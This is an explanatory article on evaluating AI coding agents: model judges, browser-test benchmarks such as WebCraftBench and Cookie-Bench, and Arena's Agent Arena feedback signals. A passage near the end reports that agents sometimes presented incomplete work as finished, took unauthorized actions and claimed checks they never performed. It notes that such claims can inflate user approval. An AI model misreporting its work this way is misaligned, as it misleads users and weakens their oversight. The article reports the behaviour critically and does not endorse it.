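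Some benchmarks report much higher agreement for current judges, usually on easier comparisons or with different measures. In *BlenderWorld* (2026), which tests models on building 3D scenes, GPT-5.6 Terra matched the majority of three human reviewers on 83% of 147 pairs. On pairs whose scores were within 10 points of each other, it matched the majority only 69% of the time. The published percentages imply that there were 70 of these pairs and that it matched the majority on about 96% of the others.

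*WebCompass* (2026) reports correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between Claude Opus 4.5's scores and human scores for web coding tasks. These correlations mainly show that the judge can tell good applications from bad ones. They could be this high even if the judge were little better than chance at choosing between two good applications, and those choices determine the order at the top of a leaderboard.

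In *WebCraftBench*, Liu and colleagues matched 168 of the 197 corrected human votes (85.3%) by testing the running applications.

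## Checklists and agents that operate the application

The surest way to find out whether a chess game lets a king castle out of check is to open the game and try it. Several benchmarks automate this kind of testing, which partly makes up for the lack of a test suite. They differ mainly in how much their designers specify in advance. Some designers script every click and expected result, while others give an agent only the user's request and let it decide what to try.

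### Scripted web tests

*Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) divides each of 50 web projects into 20 tasks that build on one another. A typical project would take a senior engineer four to eight hours. After each task, a script controls a browser and runs an average of 3.6 tests on the page. The script has to find the elements it tests, so the tasks must specify part of the page's structure. For example, one project's second task depends on an element named `main` that the first task creates. Xu and colleagues check each project for ambiguous descriptions and for tests that are too strict or too lax, the same faults that auditors found in SWE-bench.

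Because the tasks depend on one another, scoring on the first attempt ends at the first failure. A model that fails task 6 scores 5/20, or 25%, even if it could have completed the other 14. A model can therefore lose most of a project's points because of one overly strict test. The rule also magnifies differences between models. A model with a 90% chance of passing each task completes 7.9 tasks on average and scores 40%, while one with a 95% chance completes 12.2 and scores 61%. The best model in the original experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 25.1%. The benchmark saves screenshots but does not score appearance or code quality.

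In *FrontendBench*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived their requests from finished pages. A language model built a page from a short description such as "to-do list", then used that page to write a detailed request and matching tests. The request names the page's key elements, so the test script can find what to click. This solves the problem of unpredictable names, but it requires turning a loose request into a specification.

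The benchmark has 148 tasks, and a page scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Human reviewers also gave each page a 1 or a 0, depending on whether everything worked and the page looked sound. The researchers used the disagreements to correct the requests and tests, and repeated this until people and tests mostly agreed. The final agreement rate was 90.5%, but the remaining errors did not affect all models equally. The last two columns of this table follow from the published rates:

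| Model | Pass rate, tests | Pass rate, people | Pages only people passed | Pages only the tests passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3-mini | 83.1% | 83.8% | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% | 67.6% | 2 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3% | 79.7% | 16 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.9% | 68.2% | 7 | 5 |

The tests ranked DeepSeek-R1 second of the four models, but people ranked it last. The tests were mostly too strict with Gemini and too lenient with DeepSeek-R1, perhaps partly because people also judged how the pages looked. So 90% agreement on individual pages was not enough to rank the four models correctly.

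*I-WebGenBench* (2026) keeps fixed rules but does not need to know the names of the elements. It lists the controls on each generated page, applies a standard action to each one and records whether the page changes. Its 201 tasks ask for interactive pages based on scientific papers. Models reliably produced pages that compiled and looked complete, but they had much more trouble making the controls work together. The method's weakness is that it counts any change as a response, so it would not detect the error in a chess game that responds to every click but lets knights move like bishops.

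### Three screenshots and a checklist

*ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,825 requests. For each request, a script interacts with the generated application and takes one screenshot before the interaction, one during it and one after. A model judge then receives the request, the code, the screenshots and a checklist specific to that request. Each checklist has ten items worth up to ten points each. Half the items concern what is visible, and half concern the code. A language model drafted the checklists and people refined them.

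The request no longer has to name any elements, but it must be clear enough for someone to write a checklist. The researchers therefore removed underspecified requests, so the benchmark leaves out much of what people type into an arena.

Three screenshots can show that a pawn moved from e2 to e4, but not whether the game handles castling, promotion and stalemate, because reaching those positions takes many moves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss faults in long sequences of actions and in the physics of games. To find such faults, the judge has to rely on reading the code, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

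Extra screenshots helped the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 280 requests answered by six models, it agreed with professional engineers on 87.1% of pairs when given one screenshot and 91.0% when given three. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did slightly better with no screenshots (72.4%) than with three (71.3%).

The benchmark also reports 94.4% "ranking consistency" with WebDev Arena. This score is calculated by adding up how many places each model moves between the two rankings, dividing by the largest possible total and subtracting the result from 1, so it differs from the share of model pairs in the same order. The published figures fit a comparison of 12 models, for which the largest total is 72. In that case, 94.4% means that the models moved four places in total, which could be two swaps between neighbors, possibly including first and second place. A random order would score about 34% on average.

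Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models with each of two judges and found that the judges disagreed mainly about the top models. They take this as a sign that the stronger judge makes finer distinctions. It could equally mean that the top models are too close for either judge to separate.

### Agents with a list of checks

*WebGen-Bench* has 101 requests for websites and 647 checks. GPT-4o wrote the checks and people corrected them. Each check describes an action and its expected result in ordinary language, and a browser agent carries it out on the finished site. A check for a chess game might be "Move the white pawn from e2 to e4; the pawn should now be on e4 and it should be Black's turn." This check works whether players click or drag, and whatever the programmer called the functions. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) calls the approach more flexible and human-like than *FrontendBench*'s scripts.

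The requests still have to be detailed. According to *WebGen-R1* (2026), which uses the benchmark to evaluate a model trained to build websites, they specify both the functions and the visual design the user expects. With about six per site, the functional checks also miss most of what a visitor might try. *WebGen-Agent* (2025) used Qwen2.5-VL-32B for these checks and GPT-4o to grade appearance separately.

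Using an agent also introduces a new kind of error, because the result of a check depends on how well the agent uses a website.

### Broken application or lost agent

Suppose a check is "castle on the king's side" and the agent reports that nothing happened. The game may not support castling, or it may require the player to drag the king two squares, while the agent clicked on the rook. The benchmark records a failure either way. A script can make the same mistake, but it repeats it on every run, and anyone can read the script to see why. An agent may find the right action on one run and miss it on the next.

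Li and colleagues measured how common these mistakes are on the 502 small tasks mentioned in the previous section, a set called WebDevJudge-Unit. A browser agent, UI-TARS-1.5, tried the tasks, while two other models only read the code. In the table, precision is the share of the tasks a judge called possible that really were possible. Recall is the share of the possible tasks that the judge recognized. The published rates imply that 279 tasks were possible and 223 were not, which gives the last two columns:

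| Judge | Precision | Recall | Possible tasks it rejected | Impossible tasks it accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the application | 82.4% | 70.3% | 83 of 279 | 42 of 223 |
| GPT-4.1, reading code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 28 of 279 | 97 of 223 |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading code | 69.6% | 93.5% | 18 of 279 | 114 of 223 |

The agent and GPT-4.1 had the same overall accuracy, 75.1%, but made opposite mistakes. GPT-4.1 often accepted features that existed only in the code. The agent reported 264 failures, but in 83 of them (31%) the application worked.

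These errors shrink the measured differences between models. Suppose 90% of the features that model A builds work, compared with 80% for model B. An agent with UI-TARS-1.5's error rates would pass 65% of A's features and 60% of B's, which halves the gap but keeps the order. The order can change if the agent recognizes working features more reliably in one model's applications than in the other's. If A often uses drag-and-drop controls and the agent recognizes only 55% of its working features, A's score falls to 51% and A ranks below B, even though more of its features work.

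Li and colleagues also built a complete judge around the same agent. A planner turns the request into a list of checks, the agent carries them out, and a summarizer turns the results into a verdict. For the plan, they used the model-written rubrics that had also guided the human experts. The judge matched the experts' labels on 60.6% of pairs. GPT-4.1, reading the code and a screenshot of each application separately, matched them on 60.9% without a rubric and 65.0% with the same rubrics.

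The researchers attribute the poor result to errors that accumulate from one stage to the next. Some plans were too general to separate good applications from bad ones, and others were so specific that a harmless design difference counted as a failure. The agent then misread some results, and the summarizer had only the agent's reports to work from.

Combining the agent with a code reader gave a small improvement. Li and colleagues counted an interactive feature as working if either one accepted it, which raised agreement from 65.0% to 66.2% with GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% with DeepSeek-V3. Every feature that the code reader accepts still passes under this rule, so the agent can't act as the precise filter they describe. The rule recovers working features that the code reader missed, but it doesn't correct the code reader when it accepts castling code that never runs.

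UI-TARS-1.5 dates from 2025, and newer agents are much better at using websites. Benchmark designers can also remove tasks that their agent can't handle. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) keeps only the pages on which its agent completed every step of a path that people had marked out in advance, which left 103 pages with 871 actions. The agent can therefore follow the path on the original pages, but it may get lost if a model builds the same features with a different layout.

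### Exploring without a list

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cookie-Bench*, give the agent no checks at all. The benchmark has 1,000 requests, and the evaluation has three stages:

1. A model looks at the opening page, any errors and a list of the page's elements, and gives provisional scores.
2. An agent receives the request, decides what to try and uses the application while the system records video, sound and screenshots.
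3. A judge reviews all the evidence and gives final scores for functionality and aesthetics.

Requests don't have to specify as much as in the other benchmarks, since nobody writes tests or a checklist for them. The researchers still removed unclear or incomplete requests and rewrote the rest as self-contained briefs. A request for "a basic chess game" would probably be rewritten with more detail.

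The video can reveal faults that are hard to see in code or still images. In one example, a Super Mario game scored 8 out of 10 for functionality in the first stage because the code seemed to contain all the necessary rules. When the agent played it, Mario couldn't jump far enough to clear the first gap. The final score was 7, which seems generous given that fault. A checklist with the item "the player can finish the level" would have penalized this fault more. With a single overall score, the judge decides how much each fault matters, and nobody can check that decision against a fixed rule.

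An agent that explores freely can also miss features. If it never gets into check during a game of chess, it won't discover that the application wrongly lets the king castle out of check. The agent also may not test two applications equally, because it chooses a new path through each one.

To validate the method, people judged applications that four models built for 132 requests. The benchmark agreed with their overall preference on 61.6% of pairs, compared with 53.8% when judging from the code alone and 56.7% when judging from the code and one screenshot. Agreement fell to 40.6% when the agent scored each step as it went, so scoring only after collecting all the evidence made the biggest difference. The 61.6% figure is hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with each other, and ties count in the total.

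The benchmark also had a simpler version of the ambiguity about who is at fault. In the setting where models delivered a single HTML file, 856 applications failed to install, all because of timeouts in the evaluation system. In the other setting, where models built React projects with tools, 79% of the failures came from problems such as two programs trying to use the same network port, and only 21% came from errors in the models' code. Yang and colleagues found these causes by investigating the failures, which a reader who saw only the scores would have blamed on the models.

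### How WebCraftBench explores an application

*WebCraftBench*, from September 2026, uses a technique from software testing to measure how much of an application the agent has tried. Liu and colleagues took 369 requests from Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena. Half are 105 characters or shorter, but the longest has almost 38,000. Models drafted criteria for each request and people checked them, much as with the *WebCoderBench* checklists. The resulting 5,088 criteria, about 14 per request, cover functions, content and appearance.

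The agent explores the application in up to 100 steps, without access to these criteria or the source code. It is instructed to act as a software tester, discover what the application can do and try unusual cases.

Before exploration starts, a tool adds a counter to every statement in the application's JavaScript. The counters show which parts of the code have run, a measure called code coverage. If three actions in a row run no new code, a separate model reads the code that hasn't run yet and suggests what to try. For example, if no pawn has reached the far side in a chess game, the counters in the promotion code will still be at zero, and the model could suggest advancing a pawn. This addresses the problem of the lost agent, since code that hasn't run may point to something the agent missed.

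Liu and colleagues tested the guidance on 360 applications by Claude Opus 5. It raised the median share of functions that ran from 91.9% to 94.3%, and cut the number of applications below 90% from 139 to 99. The number below 70% fell only from 17 to 15. The researchers inspected applications in this last group and usually found a fault that blocked further progress, such as an error on the opening page. Low coverage after guidance is therefore fairly good evidence that the application is broken. The experiment measured only coverage, so it does not show that the guidance made the final scores more accurate.

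High coverage is weaker evidence that an application is good. If the model wrote no castling code, coverage can still reach 100%, because it only measures code that exists. If the model wrote castling code that doesn't test whether the king is in check, one legal castling move may run every line of it. The hints also come from a model that has read the source code, so the agent may find a feature that no ordinary user would discover.

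### From exploration to scores

An exploration produces far more material than a judge can read at once. The system therefore builds a state graph, in which each state is a distinct page of the application and each connection is an action that leads from one page to another. It strips out details such as styles and the time of day, then merges pages that are otherwise identical. For example, visits to the settings page at 10:01 and 10:05 become one state.

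The comparison uses the page's structure rather than its image. This works well for forms and menus, but a chess board drawn as a single image may have the same structure after every move, so the graph would show one state for the whole game. The judges also have screenshots and a record of the agent's actions, which should make this less of a problem.

Scoring starts after the exploration ends, and each dimension has its own procedure. The aesthetics score is based on up to five screenshots, chosen to look as different from one another as possible. The usability score is based on the record of actions and the state graph. For both, one model argues for the application's strengths, another lists its defects, and a judge checks their claims against the evidence. The judge scores the application five times from 0 to 5. The system drops the highest and lowest scores, averages the other three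 and multiplies by 20. Scores of 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.5 and 4.5 would give about 67 out of 100. Compared with asking a judge for a score directly, this procedure lowered the average by 15.5 points for aesthetics and 8.5 for usability. It also widened the gaps between applications that had received similar scores.

Another agent assesses the third dimension, how well the application meets the request, by searching the evidence and answering yes or no to each criterion. A yes requires evidence from the running application, so unused code earns no credit.

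Keeping exploration separate from scoring prevents the agent from checking only what is on the list, but the agent may also miss some listed items. The judge must ignore anything untested when scoring usability, whereas a functional criterion passes only if the feature was seen working, so an untested feature counts as missing. The old ambiguity therefore remains in a milder form. The eight highest-ranked models all meet between 94.6% and 97.6% of the functional criteria, so a few overlooked features could change their order on that measure.

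The choice of judge had little effect on the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 did both the exploring and the scoring in the main experiment, which covered 17 models and 6,273 applications. When Gemini 3.7 Flash scored the same evidence, 130 of the 136 pairs of models kept their order, and the top four places did not change. The lead of Claude Opus 5, in first place, grew slightly, so Opus 4.8 does not seem to have favored it. The experiment did not test a different exploring agent.

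Tencent built the benchmark and also has models in the ranking, including Hy4 preview, which came fifth. The company has not released the requests or the code, which protects the benchmark from contamination but prevents outsiders from disputing its criteria.

### Close pairs and a crash

The benchmark's 85.3% agreement with human votes comes from 197 pairs of applications, separate from the 369 requests. Agreement depends heavily on how far apart the two applications score. The table measures the difference in standard deviations:

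| Difference in score | Pairs | Same preference as people | Agreement rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.25 | 65 | 48 | 73.8% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 45 | 86.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 26 | 86.7% |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 49 | 98.0% |

The benchmark is most often wrong when its own scores are close, so users can tell which verdicts to distrust. A third of the pairs fall in the closest group, where agreement is 73.8%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Pairs from two equally strong models are more likely to be close than pairs from a strong model and a weak one, so the overall agreement rate of 85.3% depends on which models were paired in the sample. The corrected votes were also cleaner than those on a public site.

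Among the 50 pairs with the largest differences, the benchmark disagreed with the human vote only on the Sudoku pair mentioned earlier. The vote went to the polished application that crashed, while the benchmark gave the higher score to the plain one that worked, as any test suite would. An agreement rate counts this as a mistake by the benchmark, although many people who wanted to play Sudoku would also choose the working application.

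### Seventeen models in four tiers

Liu and colleagues also compared their ranking of the 17 models with Code Arena's ranking from September 10, 2026. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 is the average for unrelated orders. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With 17 models, a correlation of 0.89 means that the squared differences add up to 90. If every model moved by the same distance, that would be about 2.3 places each.

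The researchers note that the two rankings broadly agree on four tiers, made up of places 1–5, 6–10, 11–14 and 15–17. Most of the correlation can come from those tiers alone. The table shows what the formula gives if two rankings agree exactly on which models belong in each tier but differ on the order inside them:

| Order inside the tiers | Sum of squared differences | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
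| Identical | 0 | 1.00 |
| Identical, except that the top two swap places | 2 | 0.998 |
| Random | 54 on average | 0.93 |
| Exactly reversed | 108 | 0.87 |

A benchmark that separated the tiers correctly but ordered the models within each one at random would typically reach a correlation of 0.93, which is higher than *WebCraftBench*'s actual figure. Even one that reversed the order within every tier would reach 0.87. The correlation therefore can't show how well *WebCraftBench* orders the top models, and swapping the top two would change it by only about 0.002. Some of the differences between the *WebCraftBench* and Code Arena rankings may reflect real differences in performance, because most of the models ran in Claude Code for the benchmark and in Arena's own harness on Code Arena.

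Correlations are high when a comparison includes models of very different strength, because almost any sensible test can distinguish the strongest from the weakest. Adding a few old or small models would raise the correlation further without making the benchmark any better at separating the strongest ones. Someone choosing a model has usually ruled out the weakest already.

The agreement rate for close pairs better reflects how hard that choice is. Suppose people prefer model A's applications to model B's 55% of the time, and the benchmark predicts each preference correctly 74% of the time, with errors that favor neither model. A would win 52.4% of the benchmark's comparisons. With 369 requests, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the benchmark could easily rank B first. *WebCraftBench* averages scores instead of counting wins, which should make it somewhat more sensitive. Even so,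 Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, in third and fourth place, are only 0.003 standard deviations apart.

To validate a benchmark for choosing between two leading models, researchers would need to collect several hundred votes on applications from those two models and check whether the model voters prefer also scores higher on the benchmark. The 197 pairs in the *WebCraftBench* study would be too few even if they had all come from the top two models.

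## Scoring from what users do after the first answer

A pairwise vote on Code Arena records one choice between two applications. People who build software with an agent leave much more evidence of what they think of its work, because they correct it, ask for additions and eventually accept the result or give up. On June 4, 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard that scores models from this behavior instead of votes.

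### One hidden model per session

Agent Arena uses data from Agent Mode, in which a visitor works with a single agent that can run commands in a sandbox, write files and search the web. When a session starts, the site randomly chooses the orchestrator, which is the model that decides which tools to call. Only the orchestrator varies. Arena says the site does not reveal which model it chose, even at the end of the session.

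In one week around the launch, users gave these agents 160,480 tasks. According to Arena, 17.5% of the tasks were writing code and another 8.9% were debugging, and the agents wrote about 1,000 lines per coding session. Most users began by handing over a whole job, then took more control after seeing the first response.

A task can take several turns, and a session can contain several tasks. If someone asks for a chess game, has the agent fix the castling and then asks for a bakery website, the game and its fix are one task and the website is another. Many requests are as open-ended as those on Code Arena, though often longer. Arena quotes one for a browser game that should be fun "within the first ten seconds" and run at 60 frames per second. A test suite could check the frame rate, but not whether the game is fun.

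### The five original signals

Arena began with five measurements, which it calls signals:

- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's final click on the approve or disapprove button for a task was an approval.
- **Praise against complaint:** whether the user's messages during a task contained more explicit praise than explicit complaints.
- **Steerability:** how often the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it.
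- **Bash recovery:** how many more commands the agent needed after causing an error before one ran without an error, with an extra penalty for giving up. Bash is a program that runs typed commands.
- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tried to use a tool that does not exist.

The first three signals depend on the user, and the other two on the agent's computing environment. The signals can give different results for the same task. Suppose a user writes, "This is broken, the king can castle out of check." The agent fixes the rule, and the user replies, "Looks great," and clicks approve. The task counts as a confirmed success and the correction as successful. But the task fails on the second signal, which requires more compliments than complaints, because the user gave one of each.

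### Estimating a model's effect

For each signal, Agent Arena estimates how much better the outcome is with one model than with a baseline mix of models:

effect of model m = mean outcome with m − mean outcome under the baseline mix

The baseline normally gives every model an equal share. Suppose there are three models, and the outcome is the share of tasks that users approve:

| Model | Tasks approved | Baseline | Effect |
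|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| C | 50% | 60% | −10 points |

The site may not use the models equally often. If A handled 60% of the tasks, B 30% and C 10%, the approval rate over all tasks would be 65%, and A would seem only 5 points better than the mix. The estimate therefore has to weight the sessions to correct for the unequal shares, much as Chatbot Arena does for pairs it shows more often.

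The headline score, net improvement, is the plain average of a model's effects on all the signals. A model with effects of +10, +6, −2, +4 and +2 points would score +4. Because the average is unweighted, the signals on which the models differ most have the most influence on their ranking.

Like an arena score, net improvement depends on which other models are present. If model D joins the three above and users approve 80% of its tasks, the baseline rises to 65% and A's effect falls from +10 to +5, although A hasn't changed. Net improvement also doesn't show how often users approve a model's work.

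### The benefits of random assignment

Assigning models at random gives each one a similar mix of people and requests on average. If users chose their own models, the programmers with the hardest jobs might all choose the same one, and those jobs would lower its success rate. As with votes, hiding the model's name prevents its reputation from influencing the feedback.

The method scores each model by its average outcome, so cycles can't arise, and it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption that one strength per model explains every matchup. Users also see only one agent at a time, so they can't favor an agent because it appears on the left.

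However, the comparison is random only among models that were available at the same time. A model that joined in October could not have received September's tasks. Arena reduces this problem by giving recent sessions more weight, but older evidence then counts for less.

Random assignment also covers only the start of a session. How long users stay, what they correct and whether they leave feedback can all depend on the model. This affected Arena's cost measurements. Users stay longer with some models, and later tasks cost more because the model has to process a longer conversation. Suppose the first task in a session costs $1 and each later one costs 50 cents more than the last. A model whose users leave after one task averages $1 per task, while an equally efficient model whose users stay for five averages $2. Arena now counts at most the first three tasks in a session, which would lower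 the second model's average to $1.50.

Agent Mode may also replace the model during a session if a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable. Dropping these sessions would remove some of an unreliable model's worst results. Keeping them under the first model's name would credit that model with its replacement's work, but the groups being compared would still be random.

### Silent users and unnoticed faults

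Few people bother to rate software while they are using it, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose models A and B each build 1,000 chess games, of which 700 are sound. A's faulty games break obscure rules that no user notices, while B's faulty games crash. One in ten users who are happy with their game clicks approve, and three in ten users whose game crashes click disapprove:

| | Model A | Model B |
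|---|---:|---:|
| Sound games | 700 | 700 |
| Approvals | 100 | 70 |
| Disapprovals | 0 | 90 |
| Approved, out of all clicks | 100% | 44% |

A's perfect score gives no sign that 30% of its games were faulty, though crashes may well deserve a larger penalty than obscure errors.

According to Arena, Agent Mode prompts users for feedback when a task is complete, with "keep working" as the alternative. This probably increases the number of ratings, but some users may click approve just to get on with the next task. Those approvals are weaker evidence than praise users volunteer.

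Agents can also make their own faults harder to notice. At the launch, Arena reported that they sometimes presented incomplete work as complete. In October it introduced a separate Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions and looks for unauthorized actions, false statements about what the user said or did, and false claims to have finished. Arena found that even leading models sometimes claimed to have made checks they never performed. If an agent says it has tested castling, the user has less reason to try it and may approve the game straight away. The false claim would then help the model's score on Agent Arena, although it would count against the model in the Alignment Index.

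### Two signals that rewarded mistakes

Until September 30, 2026, steerability measured only how well a model responded to corrections. A model that was right the first time got no credit, while one that made many mistakes had many chances to fix them. Here is an invented example with 100 tasks for each model:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| First answers that users accept | 60 | 90 |
| Answers that users correct | 40 | 10 |
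| Corrections that succeed | 32 | 7 |
| Score from corrections only | 80% | 70% |
| Score from every answer | 66% | 88% |

Most people would rather work with B, but A scored better under the old rule. B's ten mistakes may also have come from the hardest tasks, while A's forty included easier ones. The site assigned sessions at random, but which answers needed correcting depended on the models, so the two sets of corrections were not comparable.

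The new rule evaluates every answer that Arena can judge. It also counts repeated corrections more heavily than a single correction that solves the problem. The last row of the table leaves out this weighting.

Bash recovery had the same flaw until October 12, because it excluded sessions without errors. Suppose model A makes one error in 100 commands, then fails twice more before a command works. Model B makes 20 errors in 100 commands but fixes each one on the next try. A takes three commands to recover and B takes one, so B scored better. Arena renamed the signal Bash Reliability and now measures failures per command, so A's failure rate is 3% and B's is 20%.

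The old rules also sometimes counted a search that found nothing, or a test that was working correctly, as the agent's mistake. They missed errors in piped commands, where one program passes its output to another, because Bash normally reports only whether the last program succeeded. Arena now has a model judge consider what each command was for, what happened and who caused any error. This should be more accurate, but the signal now also depends on the judge, which can make mistakes.

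The new score could have a weakness too. An agent that gives up after one error has fewer failures than one that fails three times and then succeeds, so it gets the better score unless Arena kept some version of its old penalty for giving up.

Arena said many models' scores had shifted after the Bash change, and promised to publish older scores recalculated under both new definitions. It deserves credit for explaining the changes, but for almost four months the headline score included two signals that could favor the model that made more mistakes.

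### The index since November 18

Arena revised the leaderboard again on November 18, 2026, and now calls it the Agent Arena Index. It is the equal-weighted average of four signals, according to Arena:

- **Task Completion**, the new name for confirmed success
- **Praise vs Complaint**
- **Steerability**
- **Bash Reliability**

The index no longer includes tool hallucination. At launch, Arena said it would retire signals as they lost relevance, and current models may rarely invent tools. Removing this signal raised the combined weight of the three signals that depend on users' reactions from 60% to 75% of the score.

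Arena's help page, also updated on November 18, still includes definitions that Arena replaced in the autumn, and readers could easily take them as current. It describes steerability as the rate of successful fixes after a correction. It describes Bash Reliability in one place by the errors an agent causes and in another by how quickly the agent recovers from them.

These revisions make it hard to follow progress over time. Arena (2026) reported a net improvement of 12.19% for the leading model on August 13, Claude Opus 5 at its high reasoning setting. In October, Arena reported 20.35% for Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting. The difference of about 8 points does not measure how much better the newer model is, because the mix of models had changed and Arena had redefined two of the signals.

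### Choosing a model for code

Agent Arena has had separate rankings for code, office work and general chat since August. The code category includes writing and debugging code, automating workflows and analyzing data. It covers 38.8% of tasks, some of which also belong to other categories. Arena reported that in a comparison of 13 models, Claude Opus 5 at its high setting came first overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol led for code. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did reasonably well on code but ranked more than twenty places lower for chat. The code ranking is therefore more useful than the overall ranking for choosing a coding agent.

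The leaderboard also lists the median cost per task. In October, it was $6.17 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.75 for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose net improvement of 13.72% was about 7 points lower than Opus's. These figures cover all kinds of tasks, so they are only a rough guide for coding.

### Cost, repeatability and closeness to real use

Fixed benchmarks are usually cheap to run once they are built. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks that include coding tasks, for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. Collecting votes requires people as well as computing. In late 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* was to test a public model until its rank settled, which meant 3,000 votes or fewer.

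Agent Arena needs even more activity, because a task without feedback provides no evidence for some of the signals. If users approve 70% of one model's tasks and 65% of another's, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 1,400 rated tasks per model. If one task in ten gets a rating, each model needs 14,000 tasks, which would cost about $86,000 at Claude Opus 5.5's median price. But the users also get their work done, so counting all of this as the cost of evaluation would be unfair.

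Pairwise votes have the advantage that both models answer the same request. On Agent Arena, one model might be asked to build a simple calculator and another a multiplayer game. Random assignment evens this out over many sessions, but the variation in difficulty makes small differences between models harder to detect.

Test suites are also the easiest to repeat, although an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* averages three attempts at each task for this reason. Larger models can vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Outsiders can rerun the same tasks, but they can't recreate Agent Arena's users or the conversations that followed each answer. Arena can still apply a new definition to its stored sessions, as it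 did after the autumn corrections, whereas old votes only cover the questions voters were asked at the time.

Agent Arena is the closest of the three to real use. Some users connect a GitHub repository, and the agent works on a copy of their code and opens a pull request. Whether the user merges it would be a useful signal for coding, since METR found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests. The current index doesn't include merges or anything else that happens after the session, such as whether anyone still uses the application a month later.
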